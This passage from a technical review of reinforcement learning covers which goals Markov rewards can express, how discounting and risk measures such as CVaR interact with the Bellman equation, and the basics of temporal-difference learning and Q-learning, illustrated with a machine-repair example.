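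With this arrangement, a Markov reward can express many goals that seem to need memory. The owner who wants one inspection a year can record whether it has taken place and treat the record as part of what they observe. The reward is then Markov from the owner's point of view, even though the operator earns 5 for an inspection in March and −3 for another in June. An operator who keeps no such record can't predict these rewards, so the operator still needs memory to learn how to achieve the goal.

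### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Two years before the theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues looked for tasks that a designer cannot express as a reward, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In their setup, Alice has a task in mind and must give Bob, a reward-maximising agent, a Markov reward that makes him do it. Her task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of fixed-length histories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments. Bowling and colleagues later identified which of their own conditions the main examples violate.

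The machine can illustrate what they call the steady-state case. Suppose Alice accepts only the policy "repair when Good, repair when Worn". A machine that starts Good and is repaired at every step never becomes Worn, so the policy "repair when Good, run when Worn" produces the same histories. Every reward therefore gives the two policies the same value from the starting state. Alice's preference satisfies all five axioms but breaks a separate assumption, that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the histories they eventually produce. Being unable to express such tasks as rewards seems a small loss, since Alice's demand concerns an event that cannot happen. If she suspects that a machine under constant repair could still wear out, she should add that possibility to the model.

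In the entailment case, Alice wants Bob to take different actions in two states. He may take a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. Taking the same action in both states is then also optimal, which Alice does not accept.

Alice's preferences violate temporal γ-indifference. After a₁ in the first state, she prefers a₂ in the second, and after a₂ she prefers a₁. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but can never reverse it. The same problem arises if a robot must keep moving in whichever direction it picks and its state is only its position. If the state also includes the last move, Alice can reward the robot for repeating it.

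Such tasks are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results may overstate the problem, because the tasks people care about usually have more structure than random sets of policies. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, provided Alice knows the environment exactly.

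### Constraints and multiple objectives

Owners often want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Consider an example from Bowling and colleagues in which an agent chooses L or R twice. Its histories earn two kinds of reward, which we can think of as output and safety:

| History | Output | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

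The owner wants as much expected output as possible, provided that expected safety is not negative. Let A be a coin toss between RL and RR, and let B be LL. The owner prefers A, because B breaks the safety limit. Now mix each option equally with RR:

| Option | Expected output | Expected safety | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| ½A + ½RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
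| ½B + ½RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Both mixtures respect the limit, and the one containing B has more output, so the owner's preference reverses, which violates independence. The owner's preferences also violate continuity. The owner prefers A to RR and RR to B, but any mixture of A and B that gives B a positive chance has negative expected safety and is therefore worse than RR, so no mixture is exactly as good as RR.

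The reversal also makes the owner's plans unstable. Suppose a coin toss leads to RR on heads and to a choice between A and B on tails. Before the toss, the owner plans to choose B on tails, because the plan as a whole is safe enough. If the coin lands tails and the owner applies the limit to what remains, B is forbidden and the owner switches to A. To stick to the plan, the owner would have to count the safety that heads would have brought.

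Bowling and colleagues think this kind of inconsistency is much harder to defend than a violation of independence in itself. It is more reasonable when the average covers many real cases. An owner with a thousand machines, half of which landed heads, actually has the extra safety from those machines, and a regulator might sensibly limit the average for the whole factory.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found a general condition for tasks with several objectives. They start with several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if it is the ranking given by some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. Apart from special cases in which the objectives hardly conflict, this excludes rules that:

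- put one reward first and use the others only to break ties
- rank policies by their worst score
- count how many scores reach a threshold
- maximise one score once another has reached its limit

The result is a counterpart of a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. An owner who wants to protect the worst-off worker rather than maximise the total cannot express that goal as a single Markov reward built from the workers' returns.

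Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, which is a demanding standard. If the reward only has to make one deterministic policy optimal, the task is trivial. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write this reward already knows the right action in every state and doesn't need a learner. Skalse and Abate want the full ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. They leave open how much an owner would lose by using the closest available Markov reward.

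Keeping the rewards separate makes it possible to express more goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of several Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, including Alice's. According to Bowling and colleagues, this extra freedom requires violating at least one of the five axioms.

### Goals about what could happen

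Some instructions concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. For example, an agent can obey "Always be able to return to the start" without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. They proved that for any modal task in a single environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way the task does. But no single reward does this in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no difference. To write the reward for a particular environment, the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return to the start, which is usually something the agent is supposed to find out.

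Modal tasks violate an assumption made before any of the axioms, which is that goals are preferences over histories. If a door locks behind one of two robots and neither tries the door, the robots can have identical histories. Preferences over histories must then treat them alike, but a modal task can distinguish them because only one could go back through the door.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, study a similar problem in medicine. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let one die whom the drug would have saved. This doctor cares about both what happened and what would have happened under the other treatment. Such preferences can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if an outcome includes only what happened. Koch and colleagues proved that the preferences satisfy all four axioms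 if each outcome also includes what would have happened under every other treatment. But nobody can observe the effects of two treatments on the same patient at the same time, so data usually cannot determine a treatment's expected utility.

### Whether rational agents must obey the axioms

The Markov Reward Theorem characterizes the goals that designers can write as rewards, but a rational agent might have goals of other kinds. Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. The philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed values such as justice and mercy that may be impossible to compare, and the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962. People have to choose even when they can't compare their options, so a choice can be arbitrary and need not reveal a preference, contrary to a common defense of completeness. Suppose an owner cannot decide between a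 safer factory and a more productive one. If the owner were indifferent, an extra dollar with the safer factory would be enough to make the owner choose it. If the owner still cannot decide, the owner is not indifferent and has no preference either.

A better argument for completeness is that gaps in preferences can lose the owner money. The owner might swap the safer factory plus a dollar for the productive factory, then swap that for the safer factory without the dollar. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the owner has lost a dollar. To avoid this, the owner can refuse any option that is worse than one they gave up earlier. This seems rational, although it makes the owner's choices depend on their earlier ones. Completeness is therefore hard to defend as a requirement of reason, but dropping it makes goals harder to express as Markov rewards.

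Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness also fails in evolution, because grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches and there is no fact about which is better. They are right that there is no such fact, but evolution is not an agent with preferences. A grasshopper may still rank its own options even if no ranking covers all organisms.

The case for independence is stronger, since giving it up can produce the unstable plans of the owner with a safety limit. Yet people violate it in a predictable way, known as the Allais paradox. Koch and colleagues describe experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which most people preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each, so independence requires people to choose the same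 amount both times.

No utility function for money fits both choices. With u(0) = 0, preferring the sure $3,000 means u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Preferring the 20% chance means 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000).

Koch and colleagues show that regret could explain the pattern. Someone who turns down a sure $3,000 and wins nothing knows what they have missed. If the outcome includes what the other option would have paid, both choices can maximise expected utility and no axiom fails. But if any feature of a situation may count as part of the outcome, almost any behaviour will satisfy the axioms. Anyone who uses this defence therefore has to explain which features a reasonable person may care about. These plausibly include regret but not the colour of the lottery ticket.

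Hamidi and Deacon offer a biological case against independence. Because hunger, heat and thirst can kill, they think an animal's drives work as limits, as in the problem with LL and RR. But the limit in that problem applies to an average, and an animal that starves gains nothing from the lives in which it would have eaten well. A large penalty for starving can express the goal of avoiding starvation, and it satisfies independence. Their argument works only for an animal whose goal is to limit its average risk.

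Bowling and colleagues respond to the evidence of human irrationality by separating goals from behaviour. The theorem restricts how someone states a goal, and people can pursue a well-stated goal badly. This is a good answer when the behaviour is a mistake. For example, a gambler who wants only money and sees that the two choices conflict might decide to change one. The answer is less convincing if people stand by both choices after hearing the conflict explained, because the violation may then be part of what they want. The theorem would still be true, but a Markov reward over amounts of money would not express their goal.

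### What goals are

These results assume that a goal is a preference relation and concern which rewards match it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence whose meaning is the ranking of policies that the reward produces. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

Two different rewards can also express the same goal if the designer is careful. Abel and Ho imagine a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. She would earn the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. If she also penalises herself for getting slower, the extra rewards no longer change which policy is best.

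Goals can combine in ways that behaviour cannot. A rat might curve one way to collect a blue piece of cheese on its way to a large one, and curve the other way to collect a pink piece. Averaging the two paths would take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would plan a route to all three. Abel and Ho list other languages for goals, including average reward, constraints and temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "visit the store before the office". Many of these can express more than Markov rewards, but some are harder to compute with. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms, if any, every goal should satisfy.

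Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question the usual practice of describing the states first and then assigning rewards to them. They also define goals as preferences, over probability distributions of experiences, but they derive the states from the goal. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes to it are equivalent. If the person also wants coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate category. Amir and colleagues call such categories telic states, and propose that people and animals represent the world this way.

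The advice is useful to a designer whether or not brains work like this. No Markov reward could express the goal of the robot that had to keep moving in one direction when its state was only its position. Adding its last move to the state made such a reward possible. A designer who chooses the states before thinking about the goal can unknowingly make the goal impossible to express.

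## Weighing delay and risk

Repairing a Worn machine is worthwhile only if the operator gives enough weight to later earnings. The repair immediately costs 14, because the operator pays 10 and loses the 4 that the machine would have earned. In return, the operator has a Good machine at the next step instead of a Worn one. If D is the difference in value between the two, the repair is worthwhile when γD is more than 14.

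For an operator who never repairs, a Good machine earns 6 more than a Worn one now and has a 0.8 probability of still being Good at the next step. The difference in value between the two states, D, is therefore 6 + 0.8γD, which gives D = 6/(1 − 0.8γ). Repair is worthwhile only if γD is at least 14, which requires γ to be at least 35/43, or about 0.814. With any lower γ, the operator should leave the machine Worn forever. The discount factor is part of the goal, because changing it can change the best policy even when the machine and its rewards stay the same.

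### Reasons to discount

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) complain in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that researchers usually treat γ as a fixed part of the MDP or a setting to tune, and pay little attention to how it changes the policy. They mention several reasons for discounting. An owner may prefer to earn money sooner, or may be unsure how long the factory will last. If it has a 10% chance of closing at each step, a reward t steps away arrives with probability 0.9ᵗ, so an owner who doesn't care about timing should still act as if γ were 0.9. A lower γ also makes learning more stable, because distant rewards are hard to estimate.

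If an engineer lowers the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.8 to make training more stable, the controller will never repair anything. The engineer's reason for lowering γ is unrelated to what the owner wants.

The discount factor γ is also easy to get wrong. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant stream of rewards worth over 10% more. The right γ also depends on the length of a step. If the operator starts making decisions twice as often, γ must rise from 0.9 to √0.9, or about 0.949, to discount rewards at the same rate over time.

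### Average reward

An owner who doesn't want to discount can rank policies by their long-run average reward per step. With repairs, a Good machine lasts five steps on average before it is Worn, so a typical cycle has five runs that earn 10 each and one repair that costs 10. The cycle earns 40 over six steps, or 6.67 per step. Without repairs, the machine eventually becomes Worn, and the average is 4.

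*A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) recommends this standard for systems that run continuously and whose steady performance matters most. It calls a policy ergodic if the policy can lead from any state to any other and doesn't trap the system in a fixed cycle. An ergodic policy's average reward doesn't depend on the starting state. The repairing policy is ergodic, so it averages 6.67 whether the machine starts Good or Worn.

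A disadvantage of the long-run average is that it ignores anything that happens only for a limited time. An operator who left the machine Worn for a thousand steps before making the first repair would also average 6.67. Discounting with a γ close to 1 gives nearly the same ranking but still counts temporary gains and losses. Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ converts it to a per-step figure. With γ = 0.99, a Good machine is worth about 6.69 per step with repairs and 4.29 without.

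### Plans that change with time

With a constant γ, an extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whether that day comes tomorrow or next year. Someone who makes a plan today will therefore still agree with it tomorrow, unless they learn something new.

Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe people and animals, does not have this property. In its simplest form, a reward t days away has weight 1/(1 + t). Moghimi and colleagues discuss a choice between $1 on some day and $1.10 the day after:

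| Days until the $1 | Present value of $1 | Present value of $1.10 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0323 | 0.0344 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 |

A month ahead, the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Once the $1 is less than nine days away, they prefer it. With a constant γ, the person compares 1 with 1.1γ on every date, so they always wait if γ is above about 0.909 and never wait if it is lower.

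Hyperbolic discounting can be rational. Averaging γᵗ over every γ from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives 1/(1 + t), so discounting this way would suit an owner who has no idea how likely the factory is to close. Each day it stays open is evidence that closure is unlikely, which gives the owner a reason to become more patient. After nine days the owner should multiply the next day's rewards by 10/11, as the original plan assumed. The plan fails only if the owner forgets the evidence and goes back to multiplying by 1/2.

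A learning agent can make the same mistake. Fedus and others built a learner with hyperbolic discounting in 2019, but its policy depended only on the state, so in effect it restarted the clock at every step. Moghimi and colleagues instead keep one clock running from the start, which means that the action values depend on the date:

Qₜ(s, a) = R(s, a) + (dₜ₊₁/dₜ) maxₐ′ Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)

Here dₜ is the weight of a reward t steps from the start. A test on 50 Atari games compared the two methods. The learner with a running clock did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It also beat a learner that knew the time but still restarted the discounting at every step. Since both methods used the same hyperbolic discounting, these comparisons are evidence for sticking to one plan, not for hyperbolic discounting.

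### Discounts that vary with state and action

Plans can also stay consistent when the discount factor varies from one state or action to another. Pitis imagines an agent that walks for ever along a high, middle or low path on a cliff. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the high path for ever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100.

Suppose that an agent on the middle path gets 80 by jumping down at once and 70 by jumping one step later. With γ = 0.9, one step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so walking it for ever is worth −20. Suppose also that the best plan from the high path is worth 70, or 60 if the agent delays it by one step. A step along the high path then has a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so walking it for ever is worth −30. In the model, walking the middle path is therefore worth 10 more than walking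 the high path, although it should be worth 50 less. With these figures, the 10-point gap is the same for every constant γ.

Separate discount factors solve the problem. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 give 0 for staying and 0.875 × 80 = 70 for jumping one step later. On the high path, a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 give the required 50 and 60 for the same two choices.

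Pitis derives this more general model from seven axioms. Four are versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Another requires indifference between policies that lead to identical behaviour, and another makes events in the very distant future matter less and less. The crucial one, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans the same way just before and just after taking an action, before it sees where the action has led. The agent's utilities before and after the action then represent the same preferences over lotteries, so they can differ only in their zero point and unit:

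U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

The reward R shifts the zero point and the discount factor Γ changes the unit. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same in every state, or even to stay below 1.

Earlier economists argued that Γ could never exceed 1, because the value of repeating an action with a higher Γ forever would grow without limit. Pitis replies that a rational agent needs no opinion about impossible sequences, such as a chess player making the same pawn move repeatedly. Under the Markov Reward Theorem, the discount factor can also vary, but only between 0 and 1.

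An engineer can still use a constant γ to find the best policy. Pitis proves that for any preferences of this kind, and any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the right optimal values. The rewards of −2 and −3 on the cliff came from this construction. But a reward function built this way can rank the other policies wrongly, so an agent that never finds the best policy may choose a worse one than it could have.

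### Combining goals with different time preferences

Different goals may call for different discount factors, even for one person. In Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares little about future play. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

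| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work every day after that. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it puts off work again and ends up playing every day, the worst of the four plans.

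Pitis proves that no choice of Markov reward can solve this problem in general. Under the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Each goal discounts its own future, so the future part of the sum is

w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′

where V₁′ and V₂′ are the values from the next step on. An agent with one Markov reward and one discount factor γ would instead have

γ(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′)

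These must agree for every pair of future values, so γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ. Goals with different discount factors therefore can't share a Markov reward and keep their plans consistent.

The agent can solve this by multiplying each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor after each step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for one more day before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works. This makes the reward for play depend on the past, but the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each goal.

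This gives the first day's preferences control over every later day. That may be acceptable for one person's plans, but it is harder to defend for a system that serves several generations. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the agent gradually replaces the inherited weights with current ones. In one example, the agent's preference shifts over ten days from playing daily to playing once every ten days. If the first day's preferences stay in control, the agent plays once and then works for ever, a plan worth 3.20 by those preferences. If it keeps 90% of the inherited weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's preferences, that plan is worth 3.105, only 3% less. Whether later preferences should have this influence is an ethical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

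### Averages across runs and averages over time

Maximising expected return also assumes that only the average matters, however widely the returns vary. Suppose an investor repeatedly stakes everything on a coin toss. Heads multiplies the investor's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round.

But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so over a run with equal numbers of each, wealth shrinks by a factor of √0.9 a round, or about 5%. After two rounds the investor has 225, 90, 90 or 36 with equal probability. The mean is 110.25, yet three investors in four have lost money. In a long run the share of heads is almost certain to be close to one half, so almost every investor ends up with almost nothing, while a few enormous fortunes keep the mean growing.

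Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) review this problem in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. They call a reward process ergodic if the average reward across many runs at a single step equals the average over time in one long run. In the coin-toss game these averages differ, and a policy that maximises the average across runs can be disastrous for someone who lives through only one run.

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this problem in an experiment. A learner using proximal policy optimisation, a popular general-purpose algorithm, chose what fraction of its wealth to stake in each round. In 100 test runs of 1,000 rounds, each starting with a wealth of 100, the median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When the reward was instead the change in the logarithm of wealth, the median was 5,645 and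 the mean was 15,883.

The first learner had done what it was rewarded for. Its mean over a million test runs was about 48,000, higher than the second learner's, because that many runs included some of the rare ones that ended in fortunes. The second learner could have done better. The best fixed stake for long-run growth, given by the Kelly criterion, is a quarter of one's wealth, which would typically turn 100 into about 50,000.

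Another example in the 2026 review is less convincing. A delivery robot can take a direct route, which earns an average of about 89 points per trip but has a 1% risk of destroying the robot, or a safe route, which earns 80. If a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips. An ordinary learner that takes future trips into account would therefore choose the safe route. The robot's problem comes from considering one trip at a time, whereas in the coin-toss game staking everything gives the highest expected total however many rounds there are.

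The factory machine doesn't have this problem either. Baumann and colleagues show that the two averages agree in the long run if the number of states is finite, the rewards depend only on the transitions between them, and the policy eventually settles into the same pattern from any start. With repairs, a thousand machines at a late step and one machine over a long period both average 6.67. The averages can differ if rewards depend on past winnings, if the environment keeps changing, or if some states are impossible to leave. Ordinary average-reward methods don't help with the coin toss, since they also take an expectation across runs.

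The review describes several remedies:

- A learner can estimate from data how to transform its returns so that the two averages agree. In the coin-toss game this transformation is the logarithm. The method needs a whole run of returns before it can start, and in complex environments the right transformation may vary with the state.
- A learner can maximise a mixture of expected return and the long-run growth rate. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, estimate the growth rate from a geometric mean over a short window of rewards. They prove that the geometric mean is the right measure when rewards multiply, but for other environments it is an approximation, and the user has to choose the mixture and the window.
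- A learner can face the same bet many times in each training episode and learn from the whole sequence. This works partly because the largest fortunes are so rare that training almost never includes one.

All three learned winning strategies in the coin-toss game. Researchers have otherwise tried them only in fairly simple environments, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

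### The reply from expected utility theory

An economist could say that none of this is a problem for expected utility theory. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, staking everything changes expected utility by ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.05 a round, so an investor with this utility refuses to stake everything. Any concave utility function, which gives each extra dollar less value than the last, makes an investor cautious to some degree. A designer can build the logarithm into the reward, as the 2023 experiment did, and let the agent maximise expected return as usual.

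The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics in this case. Peters and Adamou, who helped develop ergodicity economics, show in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) that maximising long-run growth is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a suitable utility function. The function is logarithmic if gains and losses multiply wealth, and linear if they add to it. The dispute is about where the function comes from. Peters and Adamou derive it from how wealth changes over time, whereas economists usually take it to describe the person's attitude to risk.

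*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), by an economist, interprets ergodicity economics as recommending that people maximise the growth rate of an investment, an idea that supporters of the approach themselves trace to Kelly in 1956. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), Doctor, Wakker and Wang reject the charge that expected utility theory confuses averages across people with averages over time. The theory ranks gambles, including those that one person takes once, and doesn't require anyone to experience the average.

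They also offer a counterexample to growth as a goal. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nearly everyone would choose B, which leaves them with $10 million with a probability above 0.999. But B has the lower average growth rate, because the power of ten that multiplies their wealth each round averages about −19 for B and −3 for A.

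The example shows that long-run growth is a poor guide when there are only three rounds. It is an equally strong objection to logarithmic utility, which also ranks A above B. Someone using expected utility theory can avoid this ranking by choosing a utility function that doesn't fall without limit as wealth approaches zero, but someone committed to maximising growth can't. The right attitude to risk also depends on more than the dynamics. A thousand investors who shared their wealth equally after every coin toss would come close to the 5% growth, so as a group they would have good reason to take a bet that would ruin each of them alone.

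In reinforcement learning, setting the reward equal to the change in wealth means choosing a utility function, and often a poor one for a system that will run only once.

### Why many risk measures break the Bellman equation

A common way to discourage risk is to score a plan by its mean return minus λ times the variance of that return. Bowling and colleagues describe a small example where this causes trouble. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether its second reward is 0 or 1.

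| Plan | Total after drawing 0 | Total after drawing 1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Choose the opposite of the draw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ and choosing the opposite of the draw scores 1, so choosing the opposite is the best plan if λ is more than 2. But once the agent has drawn 1, choosing 1 gives a certain total of 2 and choosing 0 a certain total of 1, so an agent that scores its remaining options will choose 1 and abandon the plan.

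The Bellman equation assumes that if a plan is optimal from the start, the remainder of it is optimal from each state it reaches. The variance penalty violates this assumption because a total of 2 is bad only if the total is 1 in the branch where the agent drew 0. An agent in one branch therefore can't judge its options without knowing what would have happened in the other. It also has to remember the draw, so if both draws lead to the same state, no Markov policy can carry out the plan.

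The recommended plan, choosing the opposite, is also hard to justify, because always choosing 1 never gives a lower total and gives a higher one half the time. The variance penalty is as large for an unexpected gain as for an unexpected loss, so it can lead an agent to give up money and get nothing in return. An expected utility maximiser who prefers more to less would never do this.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which standards dynamic programming can optimise exactly, in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The answer is only the mean and a family of exponential measures, also called entropic risk. For a cautious agent, an exponential measure has the form

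−(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)]

where G is the return and a larger β means more caution. It works because e^(−β(r + G′)) is e^(−βr) × e^(−βG′). A reward r that the agent has already received multiplies every option by the same positive number and can't change which one is best. With most other utility functions, past rewards can change the ranking.

### Conditional value at risk and the enlarged state

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) depends only on bad outcomes, so it does not penalise gains. At level α, it is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. An investor who stakes everything for two rounds ends with 36, 90, 90 or 225, all equally likely, so the CVaR is 36 at level 0.25 and 63, the mean of 36 and 90, at level 0.5.

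An agent that maximizes CVaR can still be indifferent to extra reward. In the problem with two draws, the worst half of the totals is 1 under either plan, so both plans have a CVaR of 1 at level 0.5. An agent that has drawn 1 therefore has no reason to choose 1 over 0. More generally, an agent that has done well early may become indifferent to what happens next, because its result can no longer fall among the worst.

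Like the variance penalty, CVaR doesn't fit the ordinary Bellman equation. The way round this is to add the rewards received so far to the state, a quantity that *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls the stock. For many risk measures, some best policy then depends only on the enlarged state. CVaR and the variance penalty also need a number fixed in advance. For CVaR, the formula is

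CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] }

For a fixed threshold b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. This is an ordinary expected utility problem if the agent knows how much it has earned. The designer solves it for many values of b and keeps the best solution.

The same method works for the variance penalty, with a target m in place of the threshold. The agent maximises the expected value of G − λ(G − m)², and the designer then searches for the best m. With λ = 3, the best target is 1. After drawing 1, choosing 0 scores 1 − 0 = 1, and choosing 1 scores 2 − 3 = −1. The agent now carries out the plan because it judges its total against a target set before the draw, but the plan itself is no better than before.

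Moghimi and colleagues extend the method to general discounting by also adding the date to the state. With discounting, even an exponential measure needs the date. A reward far from the start has a small weight, so a gamble over it hardly affects the total, and the agent becomes almost indifferent to risk in later decisions. An owner who fears an accident in ten years as much as one tomorrow would not want the agent to behave this way.

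### Learning the whole distribution

To calculate CVaR, an agent needs more than the mean return. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability distribution of the return from each state and action. It uses a version of the Bellman equation in which the return has the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. The number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so practical methods store a summary, such as a thousand evenly spaced quantiles.

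Marthe and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error in CVaR and similar measures. The limit is proportional to the square of the number of steps and inversely proportional to the number of quantiles, so doubling the length of the task requires four times as many quantiles for the same guarantee.

Knowing the distribution helps an agent evaluate a policy but doesn't make it stick to a plan. If the agent chooses the action with the best risk score for the remaining return at each step, it behaves like the agent that drew 1 and changed its plan. Marthe and colleagues' result applies even to methods that use full distributions. The 2025 method can optimise more measures because it combines the distributions with the stock.

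Attitudes to delay and risk also affect each other. Moghimi and colleagues show this with an agent that must walk to one of six targets, numbered from nearest to farthest. Target 4 pays a certain 20. The others pay one of two amounts with equal probability: 40 or 0 at target 1, 70 or 0 at target 2, 40 or 10 at target 3, 70 or 20 at target 5, and 40 or 30 at target 6. The best target depends on both attitudes:

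| Attitude to risk | Constant discounting (γ = 0.8) | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (mean return) | 2 | 1 |
| Cautious (β = 0.5) | 3 | 5 |
| Very cautious (β = 1.5) | 4 | 6 |

Switching from a γ of 0.8 to hyperbolic discounting makes the indifferent agent choose a nearer target and both cautious agents choose a farther one. Hyperbolic discounting penalises the first few steps of delay more and later steps less, so the indifferent agent takes the nearest gamble. The cautious agents have already ruled out the nearby gambles, and they now lose less by walking on to a safer payoff.

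## Learning a policy from experience

A new operator who doesn't know the machine's transition probabilities can observe only what happens, such as that the machine was Good, ran, earned 10 and is now Worn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares learning from such experience with dynamic programming. Each sweep of dynamic programming revises the values of all states, whereas a learner revises only the value of the state and action it has just tried. Learning this way approaches the solution much more slowly, and in Rawat's simulations dynamic programming generally does at least as well wherever it is feasible.

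### Temporal-difference learning

The most direct way to estimate a policy's values is to follow the policy, record the return from each state, and average the returns for each state. Researchers call this the Monte Carlo method. It suits games because they end, but a factory machine might run for years before an operator could record a complete return.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the current estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the return. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, the agent makes the update

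V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one that includes the latest reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this gap that the update closes. Suppose the operator values a Good machine at 60 and a Worn one at 50, with γ = 0.9. Running a Good machine earns 10 and leaves it Worn, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 and the error is −5. With α = 0.5, the value of a Good machine falls to 57.5. Neuroscientists have found brain signals that resemble this error.

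The agent stores one number per state and can forget each transition after using it. But TD learning relies on the Markov property, as an example from Sutton and Barto shows. In eight short episodes, a process visits state B eight times, and six of those visits end with a reward of 1 and two with 0. Only one episode began in state A, which led to B with no reward, and that episode ended with 0. Monte Carlo estimates the value of A as 0, the only return observed from A. TD learning, applied to the same data until the values settle, gives ¾, because A led to B and B has a value of ¾. This is the better prediction if B has the Markov property, but it may be much too high if arriving from A makes B less rewarding.

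### Q-learning

A Q-learning agent stores an estimate of every action value, so it can choose between actions without knowing where each one leads:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

This resembles the Bellman optimality equation, with one observed transition in place of an average over all possible ones.

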